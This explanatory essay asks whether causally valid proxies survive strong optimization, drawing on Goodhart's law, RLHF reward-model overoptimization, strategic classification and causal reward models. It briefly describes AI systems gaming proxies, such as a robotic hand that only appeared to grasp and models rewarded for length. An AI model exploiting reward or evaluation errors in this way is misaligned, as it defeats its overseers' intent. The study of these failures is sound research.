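# When Causally Valid Proxies Fail Under Strong Optimization

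## Proxies, targets and optimization pressure

A proxy is a measured quantity that someone optimizes in place of a target that is harder to measure. Universities admit students on exam marks because they cannot directly observe what applicants know. Similarly, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so companies that develop language models train a second model to score answers, then adjust the first model until its scores go up. Goodhart's law expresses a common worry about this practice, which is that a proxy stops tracking its target if people optimize it hard enough.

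Researchers disagree about which proxies are safe to optimize. Some argue that a proxy is safe if raising it causes the target to rise, because rewarding people for raising the proxy then rewards a real improvement. Others argue that a causal relation can hold only under ordinary conditions, or that measurement error can outweigh it at the extreme values that strong optimization reaches. Both sides use the same few definitions from statistics and machine learning.

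### Target, proxy and error

The proxy U can be written as U = V + X, where V is the target and X is the error, defined as U − V. The equation is therefore true by definition for any two quantities on the same scale. Assumptions enter only when we specify how X behaves, for instance that it is independent of V or that it rarely gets large.

In the exam example, V is the applicant's knowledge, expressed in marks, and U is their exam mark. If an applicant's knowledge is worth 60 marks and they score 72, the error is 12, made up of luck with the questions, practice at sitting exams and perhaps a generous examiner.

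In the AI case, the proxy is the score of a reward model, which developers train on human judgments. The reward models studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use reward models for tasks that are hard to judge automatically, such as writing summaries or giving general assistance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes three stages in the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start from a pretrained language model, fit a reward function to data from human annotators, and then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Here U is the reward model's score and V is how good the answer really is. The error comes from too little data, the annotators'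 biases and other sources.

V is what the designer wants, which may differ from what the annotators approve. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between a reward model and its labels from the gap between the labels and what people intend. As an example of the second gap, they cite a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Both gaps belong in X.

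### Three ways of optimizing a proxy

The simplest way to select on a proxy is to keep the top-scoring fraction, as when an admissions office ranks applicants by mark and takes the best 1%. Suppose each mark is the sum of knowledge, which averages 50, and error, which averages zero, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10. The admitted group then scores about 88 on average, but its knowledge averages only about 69. If the office could rank by knowledge directly, average knowledge would be about 77. Selecting by mark still helps, since 69 is well above 50, but half of the admitted group's apparent advantage over the average applicant is error.

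The usual form of selection for language models is best-of-n. The developer samples n answers to the same prompt, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. This does not train the language model. A larger n means stronger selection and a higher expected score.

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the model. The model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Each repetition of this cycle builds on the last, so answers that the original model would almost never have produced can become common. Best-of-n can only return one of n ordinary samples.

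Optimization pressure is how strongly one of these methods selects for a high proxy value. The fraction kept is a natural measure of it for the first method, and the number of samples is a natural measure for the second. Reinforcement learning has no such obvious measure, so researchers measure how much training has changed the model.

### The reference policy and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy in this sense, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before optimization, and π is the model afterward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between them is

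KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers y. For each answer one takes the log of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and then averages over the answers that the optimized policy gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere.

If only the top fraction q of answers is kept, each remaining answer becomes 1/q times as probable, so the divergence from the original distribution is log(1/q). This is 4.6 nats for the top 1% and 6.9 nats for the top 0.1%.

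For best-of-n the formula is

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The bound can be derived by replacing each answer with its rank among all possible answers, written as a number u between 0 and 1. Under the reference policy, u is uniform. The highest of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the log of that density gives the bound. It is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The latter is about one nat less than the value for keeping only the top thousandth of answers, because the best of 1,000 draws falls outside the top thousandth about 37% of the time.

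Much of the earlier literature gave the formula as an equality, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n samples rarely include the same one twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states the same bound.

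In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, so when Gao and colleagues went from 1,000 samples to 60,000, it rose only from about 6 nats to about 10. KL divergence works well as a measure of optimization pressure within a single method, but they warn against using it to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to reach the point of overoptimization, where further optimization of the proxy lowers the target. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without adding pressure, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence.

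KL divergence also appears inside the training objective. In RLHF the developer usually maximizes

E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀),

the expected reward minus a charge for distance, with β setting the price. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which Beirami and colleagues give: each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β). Take two answers whose scores differ by 3. With β = 1 the optimization multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by about 20. With β = 0.1 the factor is about ten trillion. A low β therefore means strong pressure. The purpose of the penalty, as Kwa and colleagues explain it, is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate enough to be useful; whether it manages to do so is a separate dispute.

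### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He had seen this happen at the Bank of England, where in 1970 he worked on estimates that showed a stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that work as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, which it did in 1971. By 1973 lending and the money supply had grown far faster than the relation predicted. Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates.

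The relation had not been an illusion, and on this point Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, is explicit: spurious correlations are a real hazard, but the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data came in. In a speech for the Bank of England, Huw Pill, in *What did the monetarists ever do for us?*, connects the law with the discredit into which money-supply policies fell after the late 1970s and early 1980s. Later writers widened it into the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. ("Target" in that sentence means the number people aim at, which is U here and not V.)

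Goodhart's law covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, expanding a list that Garrabrant drew up in 2017.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for high error, so the target falls short of the proxy, as with the applicants who scored 88 and knew 69.
- Extremal: optimization moves the system to values where the observed relation between proxy and target no longer holds.
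- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy, or on a variable connected with it, and the intervention itself breaks the link to the target.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, acts on the measure in ways that defeat its purpose.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of these kinds, causal and extremal. In the causal example, informative answers tend to be long, but length adds nothing by itself. A reward model may then learn to favor length, and optimization yields longer answers that are no better. In the extremal example, longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data. The model therefore learns to reward length without limit, and optimization produces answers so long that the added length no longer improves them.

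Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional and extremal Goodhart effects using only a threshold. A regulator looks at the possible states of a system and permits only those in which the proxy U is at least some value c. Manheim and Garrabrant write that these two effects occur "regardless of causal structure". Neither requires anyone to try to cheat or to intervene in the system, though the causal Goodhart effect does require an intervention.

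### Heavy and light tails

How badly the regressional effect bites depends on how often large errors occur, and for this statisticians look at the tail of a distribution, the probability P(X > x) that a value exceeds x. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

The extreme values of a heavy-tailed distribution become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the tail is multiplied by a growing exponential, the product eventually grows without limit, however slowly the exponential grows. Distributions that fail this test, such as the normal and the exponential, are light-tailed.

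The difference between light and heavy tails is hard to see near the center of a distribution and enormous further out. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a value more than 10 units from the center, in either direction, is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. For a symmetric power law in which the probability of a value more than x units from the center is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more, the same probability is one in a thousand. This power law is somewhat more spread out than the normal, but rescaling it to the same standard deviation only lowers the probability to about one in 5,200. Moving the threshold from 10 to 11 units divides the normal's tail probability by roughly 40,000 and reduces the original power law's by about a quarter.

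Heavy tails also change where a large total comes from. In the exam example, knowledge and error were normally distributed with equal spread, so they contributed equally to a very high mark. Kwa and colleagues note that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, the most likely explanation is that one of them is extreme, rather than that both are equally large.

A reward model's scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because its inputs are texts of limited length, so there are finitely many of them and the scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

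Neither the definition of a tail nor the threshold that Manheim and Garrabrant use refers to the direction of cause and effect. In the exam example, the target causes the proxy, because knowledge produces marks. In other cases, the proxy causes the target. *New paper*, a summary of the four kinds from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of height in basketball, where being tall directly helps a player. A proxy like this is causally valid, meaning that intervening to raise it raises the target within the observed range. It avoids the most common causal failure, in which people raise a number that is only a symptom of what they want. Regressional and extremal effects don't depend on that mistake, so they can still affect a causally valid proxy when it is optimized hard.

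## The view that a causal proxy rewards improvement and not gaming

People who know how they will be scored change what they do. Computer scientists study this under the name strategic classification, and the case for causal proxies comes mostly from that field. At first, however, researchers in the field treated every such change as an attempt to cheat.

### When every response counts as gaming

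*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books at home to choose its students. But books are cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

"Strategic Classification" models classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and Contestant, who has seen the rule, may change their features at a cost before Jury applies it. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so they make a change if it turns rejection into acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants its verdict on the changed features to match the correct verdict on the original ones. If an unqualified student studied hard enough to become qualified and Jury accepted them, this would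 therefore count as an error.

In the simplest case, Jury's best defense is to raise the cutoff. Suppose the school wants families that already own more than 100 books, and that a book costs 0.02 on the game's scale. If the school publishes a cutoff of 200, a family with more than 100 books can reach it for less than 2, and a family with 100 or fewer can't. The school sorts everyone correctly, but a family with 120 books has to buy 80 more for no purpose. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get close to the best possible accuracy for a broad class of costs like this one, in which each state has a price that doesn't depend on how a person reached it. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard.

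### Responses as interventions

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) drops the assumption that people's responses to a classifier leave the target unchanged. In its running example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and some applicants respond by contributing more. The extra contributions add nothing to their skill if people contribute because they are already skilled, but if contributing makes people more skilled, the company has given applicants a reason to improve.

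To make this precise, they use a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value, which changes the variables downstream of it but not those upstream.

The analysis starts with a person who has features x and faces a rule f. The person picks the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), the score they will get minus the cost of the change. Miller and colleagues treat that change as an intervention and ask what the target would have been for this same person with the new features. Averaging over the population gives the improvement that the rule produces:

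I(f) = E[V after people respond to f] − E[V].

The rule incentivizes improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Informally, gaming means raising the prediction without changing the target, but the formal definition also includes responses that lower the target.

Only changes to causes of the target can produce improvement, but a rule can produce it without scoring those causes directly. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample that fits the exam case well. Suppose study X causes knowledge V, knowledge causes the exam mark Z, and the school scores only the mark. Students can study more or raise the mark directly by practicing exam technique, or do both. Let the cost of changing study by a and the mark by b be ½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), with C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The best response is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.75, students increase study by 0.75 and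 the mark by 1.25, and knowledge rises by 0.75. The negative C₁₂ means that raising both together has a lower cost than raising the mark alone. If C₁₂ were +0.75, students would study less and knowledge would fall by 0.75. Whether a rule produces improvement therefore depends on people's costs as well as on the causal graph.

### A lender's two rules

Consider a lender who wants borrowers to repay. Suppose that for incomes between $20,000 and $50,000, the chance of repayment in percent is 40 plus the applicant's income in thousands of dollars. The number of credit cards a person holds has no effect on repayment, but in the lender's records people hold one card for every $10,000 of income. Both features therefore predict repayment equally well, and the lender could use either of these scores:

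- income rule: 40 + income in thousands;
- card rule: 40 + 10 × number of cards.

An applicant earns $30,000 and has three credit cards. Her chance of repaying is 70%, both scores are 70, and the lender requires 80. The loan is worth $3,000 to her. Opening another card would cost her $50 in time and trouble. She could also raise her income by $10,000 by working extra shifts, but she dislikes them enough that she would want another $2,000 on top of the pay.

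Under the card rule, she opens a fourth card. Her score rises to 80 and she gets the loan, but her chance of repaying stays at 70%. Under the income rule, she takes the shifts, and both her score and her chance of repaying rise to 80%. If 100 applicants like her do the same, the lender can expect 70 of them to repay under the card rule and 80 under the income rule. In the notation above, I(f) is zero for the card rule and 10 percentage points for the income rule.

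Applicants are equally self-interested under both rules, but those who exploit the income rule become better borrowers, so the lender can publish it without fear. This is the main argument for causal proxies. Hardt and colleagues note that worries about gaming are a common reason for keeping scoring rules secret, and a causal rule would remove much of that reason.

Applicants can still game a rule that includes a cause if it also includes a correlate that is cheaper to change. A lender who averaged the two scores would give 0.5 points for each extra $1,000 of income and 5 points for each extra card. The applicant could gain her 10 points with two cards, for $100, or with $20,000 of extra income, and she would choose the cards. The argument also holds only if income really changes. A forged payslip raises recorded income without making repayment more likely.

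### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

In the example we stipulated that income causes repayment. A real lender would have to find out whether it does, and intuition is unreliable. For instance, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds like it would.

They define the good incentives problem as finding a rule with I(f) > 0, or reporting that none exists, given a cost function and the joint distribution of features and target. Their main theorem shows that anyone who could solve this problem could also work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph.

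The proof assumes a solver for the good incentives problem and a graph in which we know which variables are linked but not the direction of the arrows. We can find the direction of each link with one call to the solver. For a link between A and B, we name B as the target and choose costs so that people can change A for free and will never find it worthwhile to change anything else. If A causes B, some change to A raises B, so the solver has to return a rule. If B causes A, then A can't also affect B, since the graph would contain a loop. No change to A raises B, so the solver has to report failure.

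Past records alone, however many, generally can't determine the direction of a causal arrow. The lender's records fit the card rule and the income rule equally well. A method that reliably produces improvement must therefore use other causal knowledge, whether or not its designers describe it that way. Building that knowledge into the cost function doesn't remove the need for it. In several earlier models, actions cost more the more they raise the target, and Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function also reveals the direction of every arrow.

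They add that these are "not hardness results per se". Experiments can reveal causes, and the proof doesn't imply that they require unusually large resources. The theorem also assumes that features have bounded values and that every cause can be changed in some way that raises its effect on average. The second assumption holds in a large family of models in which noise is added to the effect of the causes. It fails if, for instance, the effect is the cause multiplied by a random factor that averages zero.

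The theorem supports only part of the view. It shows that a designer needs causal knowledge to reward improvement, but it doesn't show that rewarding a cause is sufficient. The condition requires only that some change to the cause helps, and the rule in the proof rewards people for moving the cause to a particular helpful value. A proxy that rewards increasing the cause without limit requires a stronger assumption about how the effect changes as the cause increases.

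### Later models

One reply to the theorem is that people's responses can serve as the experiment. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021), a learner publishes a weight for each feature, people change whichever feature raises their score most for the effort, and the learner refits the weights to the new features and outcomes. A lender who began with the card rule would see applicants open cards without repaying any more often. The correlation between cards and repayment would weaken, and the lender would give cards less weight at the next refit. The lender would keep a correct weight on income, because higher incomes would lead to more repayment. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true causal weights for every feature that enough people change.

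The effect of a feature is harder to learn when nobody changes it. In one of their examples, the second of two features has twice the effect of the first, everyone starts at zero on both, and the learner starts with more weight on the first, so everyone changes only that one. The learner estimates the first feature's effect correctly but has no evidence about the second, so it gives the second a weight of zero and nobody ever changes it. Bechavod and colleagues fix this by having the learner put large weights on unexplored combinations of features, which eventually gets people to change all the features. They also require the changes to be real, because the learner can't learn about causes from faked changes.

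Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, aim for accurate prediction rather than improvement, but they give another argument for causal features. If a rule uses only causes of the target, and these are independent of any unobserved causes, then the relation between features and target stays the same after people respond to the rule. For example, borrowers who earn $40,000 repay 80% of the time whether they always earned that much or took on shifts to get the loan. With a rule based on correlates, the relation can change, since having a fourth credit card predicts repayment differently once people open cards to get loans.

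Their method learns how outcomes depend on features from data gathered both before and after people respond. They tested it on a card-fraud dataset, with simulated responses and with outcomes generated by a model they fitted to the data. It reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for a method that anticipated responses but assumed fixed outcomes, and 66.7% for one that ignored responses. The overall rate of improvement in outcomes was 12.2% with their method and 0.8% with the one that assumed fixed outcomes. However, people's average benefit after costs was lower with their method than with either alternative.

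*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) treats improvement as the normal result of responding. It assumes that the chance of a good outcome never falls when a feature rises, so a response can raise a person's qualification but can't lower it. With a single feature, the paper proves that the most accurate cutoff is at least as high as the one that ignores responses and no higher than the one that treats them all as gaming. Jury's defense in the school example can therefore set the cutoff too high if some families read the books they buy.

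Shrivastava and colleagues tested their classifier on census income data, where 2,640 people changed their features in response to it and 2,310 of them improved. With an ordinary classifier that ignored responses, 4,091 people changed their features and 1,330 improved. As in the fraud experiment, a model generated the responses and the later outcomes. The experiment also used only features for which a higher value goes with a higher estimated chance of a good outcome, so it can't test whether more of a feature always helps.

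The four causal models differ in their assumptions about how features affect the target and how far people can change those features.

| Work | How the target depends on the features | How far features can move |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Any function, if some change to each cause raises its effect on average | Bounded values in the main theorem; costs decide which changes people make |
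| Bechavod and colleagues | Linear | Features start between −1 and 1; each person changes one, by their budget divided by its unit cost |
| Horowitz and Rosenfeld | Any function of the observed and unobserved causes | Any change with a quadratic cost below 2 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Non-decreasing in a weighted sum with no negative weights | Each feature can rise by at most the benefit of acceptance divided by its unit cost |

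In the linear and monotone models, a cause that helps over the observed range helps at every other value by assumption. Critics of causal proxies reject this assumption. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their model extrapolates beyond the original data.

### Reward models that respond to causes

Training a language model against a reward model is like publishing a rule to applicants, because it makes high-scoring answers more common whether they are correct or just long. If the score depended only on the attributes that make an answer good, then by the same argument training could raise the score only by improving the answers.

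Several groups have tried to build reward models of this kind. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) sorts the attempts into those that weaken the influence of spurious attributes, such as length, and those that strengthen the influence of causal ones.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do both by adding training examples. Their method, Crome, uses a large language model to identify the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites existing answers so that one of these attributes gets better or worse and the rest change as little as possible. The reward model trains on these pairs, with the better version marked as preferred. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to a question that neither addresses,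 labeled as ties. Since both answers are now irrelevant, differences in length or style should not affect the reward, and the method does not need a list of spurious attributes.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, a Crome model built on Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for a plain reward model. Most of the gain came from safety questions (87.1% against 77.5%) and reasoning questions (94.4% against 85.9%), while scores on ordinary chat hardly changed. Srivastava and colleagues also used both reward models for best-of-n selection and had GPT-4 compare the chosen answers. Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% with n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% with n = 32. The rest were ties.

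Crome's advantage held at about two to one as n rose in best-of-n sampling, but this is light optimization. By the standard formula, 32 samples amount to at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence, while Gao and colleagues went to about 10. The comparison also shows only that Crome picks better answers than the other reward model, not whether the answers would keep improving under stronger optimization. Srivastava and colleagues' theory of the method can't settle this, because it treats each attribute as either present or absent and so can't represent too much of one.

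Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. Their CausalRM splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one, which they call causal. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make those estimates fail. Training also penalizes the causal part for carrying more information than necessary.

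CausalRM was tested with a spurious cue in the training data. The phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. On test answers that carried the phrase at random, a standard reward model trained on this data was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7 points.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the target could be measured directly as the share of correct final answers. On five test sets from outside the training data, the starting model averaged 80.0%. Training against the standard reward model raised this to 83.1%, and training against CausalRM raised it to 89.6%. Despite the higher averages, accuracy fell in some cases. On GSM-Hard, one of the five test sets, training against the standard reward model lowered accuracy from 54.5%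 to 50.3%, while training against CausalRM raised it to 71.0%.

These results are good evidence that removing spurious cues helps under ordinary amounts of training. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from causal reasoning. GoalRM, a rival method that makes no causal split, reached 88.5% on the same five test sets. The part of the representation that Yang and colleagues call causal is the part that best predicts people's preferences in the training data, which is a statistical property. If people reliably preferred longer answers, length could enter that part as easily as correctness. Crome does use causal judgments about what makes an answer good, but a language model generates them, and Crome's training pairs label more of each listed attribute as better.

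## The view that a causal relation holds only over a range

In the lending example, the income rule gives an applicant earning $70,000 a 110% chance of repaying, which is impossible. The lender is right that income is a cause of repayment, but the rule describes its effect only for the incomes in the lender's records, which stop at $50,000.

This failure is mild, since earning more does not make a borrower who is already certain to repay less likely to do so. Critics of causal proxies worry about worse cases, in which raising a cause past some point lowers the target.

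### The two forms of the extremal effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal Goodhart effect into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, a single relation between proxy and target holds everywhere, but the designer has only an approximation of it. There may have been too few observations to reveal the true relation, or the designer may have wanted something simple. They write the proxy as

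U(s) = V(s) + V′(s),

where s is the state of the system and the second term is the error that comes from simplifying. Unlike luck in an exam, this error isn't random. It is small in the states where the designer collected data and can be large elsewhere. For example, someone may fit a straight line because the higher-order terms of the true relation are small in the observed region. Selecting on the line then moves the system to where those terms matter.

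In the second form, a change in regime, the relation itself is different beyond some boundary a. The simplest model is

V = U + x if U ≤ a, and V = U + y if U > a.

Suppose that a = 10, x = 0 and y = −8. Up to U = 10, the proxy equals the target. At U = 11 the target is 3, and it doesn't get back to 10 until U = 18. More data from below the boundary would not help the designer, who already has a perfect model of that region.

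The paper gives two examples of a change in regime, both involving wind. In the first, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the relation between measured wind speed and wind damage changes. In the second, wind speed depends on height above the ground, but this relation changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, which is the lowest part of the atmosphere, where friction with the ground slows the wind. Someone could learn the correct relation at low altitude, then go higher in search of wind and reach air where it no longer holds.

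In the altitude example, Manheim and Garrabrant treat height (the proxy) as a cause of wind speed (the target), and the extremal effect still occurs.

Garrabrant's original list, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates the extremal effect with the earlier example of height in basketball. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, would have struggled to play. A pituitary disorder made him grow to 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Data on people who grew normally would not have shown these problems.

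Such cases are also hard to detect from a correlation, because very high proxy values are so rare that the target can be poor in all of them without noticeably weakening the overall correlation. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which proxy and target are correlated normal quantities, but only combinations inside a circle are possible. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has radius 5 around the average. Among samples with a proxy value of 3, the target averages about 2.4. This average peaks at about 2.7, near a proxy value of 3.6, and fewer than one sample in 5,000 has a higher proxy value. At a proxy value of 4.9 the target can't be above 1, and at 5, the highest possible proxy value, it is exactly 0.

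Someone who keeps the highest-scoring sample would therefore get better results at first as they draw more samples, but would eventually get a target value near 0. With these numbers, finding a proxy value of 4.9 would take more than ten trillion samples, so this kind of limit matters only to an optimizer strong enough to reach it.

### A cause that turns harmful

The circle example involves only a correlation. The following one has a causal proxy, and it shows model insufficiency with nothing else going wrong. A feature h causes the target according to

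V = 2h − 0.1h²,

with no noise and no other influences. The designer has seen values of h only between 0 and 2, spread evenly. In that range each further unit of h adds between 1.6 and 2 units to the target, so every experiment that raises h finds a benefit. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1.8 and an R² above 0.999, which means that it accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in V. The line is never off by more than 0.07, while V ranges from 0 to 3.6. The designer adopts the line as the proxy U.

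| h | Target V | Proxy U (the line) | Error X = U − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| 30 | −30.0 | 54.1 | 84.1 |

The target peaks at h = 10, five times the highest value the designer has seen, and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising at the same rate. If an optimizer is free to raise h, nothing in the proxy stops it at 10, or at 30.

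The designer has avoided the usual mistakes. The feature is a cause of the target, nothing confounds their relation, and experiments confirmed the benefit. Repeating the measurements wouldn't average out the error, because it is a fixed function of h.

Noiseless data make the designer's task too easy, because someone who suspected a quadratic could recover it exactly from three points. Suppose instead that each measurement of V had random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about as large as the variation that h produces in this range. With 100 measurements, the standard error of the estimated curvature would be more than three times the true curvature. The designer would need about 4,500 measurements for the estimate to be typically two standard errors from zero. With fewer, a careful statistician might well prefer the straight line.

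The harm depends on how far the optimizer can raise h. If it can raise h only to 5, rewarding the line more than doubles the target, from 3.6 to 7.5. If it can raise h to 15, the target peaks and then falls back to 7.5, and at 20 the target falls to zero.

### Rewarded attributes that drain the others

A target can also fall even though increasing any one of its causes would still raise it if the others stayed fixed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but rewards a system for only some of them. The target V strictly increases in every attribute, but the attributes share limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also strictly increases in every attribute. Once the resources are fully in use, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

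In the paper's example, a company's recommendation system affects four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The target is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are finite, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality can be measured at some cost, so the company rewards those two. In the paper's simulation, the target rises, levels off, and then falls quickly, and the same happens whichever two of the four the company rewards.

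Suppose the two rewarded attributes, revenue and engagement quality, start at 1 each, the other two, diversity and well-being, start at 7 each, and nothing can go below zero. The target is then 16, and the resources are fully in use. If the system raises the rewarded attributes equally and lowers the other two equally, the target climbs to 20 when all four reach 5. If the system continues, the rewarded attributes end at about 7.1 each and the others at 0, which brings the target down to 14.1, lower than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

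The unrewarded attributes end at zero, their lower bound, because the optimizer can still increase the proxy whenever one of them is above it. It can lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

Draining the unrewarded attributes isn't always a net loss, and the main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions under which it is. For any level v, however low, optimization eventually takes the target to v or below if two conditions hold:

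- For every level of the target, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is compact. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world, in whatever direction, is either impossible or bad.
- At least one unrewarded attribute has a low enough lower bound, so that things can get bad enough before it runs out.

The result covers every continuous proxy that strictly increases in the attributes it rewards. It holds for any optimization algorithm that eventually drives the proxy as high as it can go. The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general, because without it an optimizer can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while the target keeps returning to an acceptable level. The loss in the recommendation example is limited because the constraint on squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10.

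Diminishing returns can guarantee compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value an extra unit adds, divided by the resources it uses. Compactness holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero, if the attributes contribute separately to both V and C, and if an extra unit always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

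The theorem wouldn't apply if returns stayed constant. Suppose two attributes always trade one for one, and the rewarded one is always worth twice as much. An optimizer that wasted nothing could reduce the other attribute forever, and the target would keep rising. The theorem therefore proves that an incomplete proxy fails if the world has diminishing returns of this kind and the optimizer can go far enough, but not that a given real proxy will fail.

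A causal test carried out at the start would not reveal the problem. Raising revenue while holding everything else fixed helps at every level. A more realistic experiment that let the other attributes respond would also show a benefit. Raising both rewarded attributes from 1 to 2 lowers the other two from 7 to about 6.8, but the target still rises from 16 to 17.6.

The same paper shows that a causal proxy can be reliable near the current state. Suppose the optimizer wastes nothing, extra units of an attribute add no more than earlier ones did, and a similar condition holds for costs. If the designer rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, then in some region around that state any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the target. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so the rewarded attributes start with a sensitivity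 of 0.5 and the others with about 0.07. All four sensitivities equal 0.1 when each attribute reaches 5, which is where the target peaks.

A designer who tracked sensitivities could stop there or switch to another proxy whenever the ranking changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updating produces steady improvement if the system changes slowly enough for the designer to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their work among several papers that consider limiting optimization power to protect against badly specified objectives.

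### Treatments that improve the measure and harm the patient

Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so medical researchers often measure a proxy, called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure. If a drug improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate benefits patients, it seems to follow that the drug benefits patients.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that this inference is invalid. A treatment can have a positive effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment can still have a negative effect on the outcome. They called this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states it in terms of average causal effects, so the problem remains even if both links are causal.

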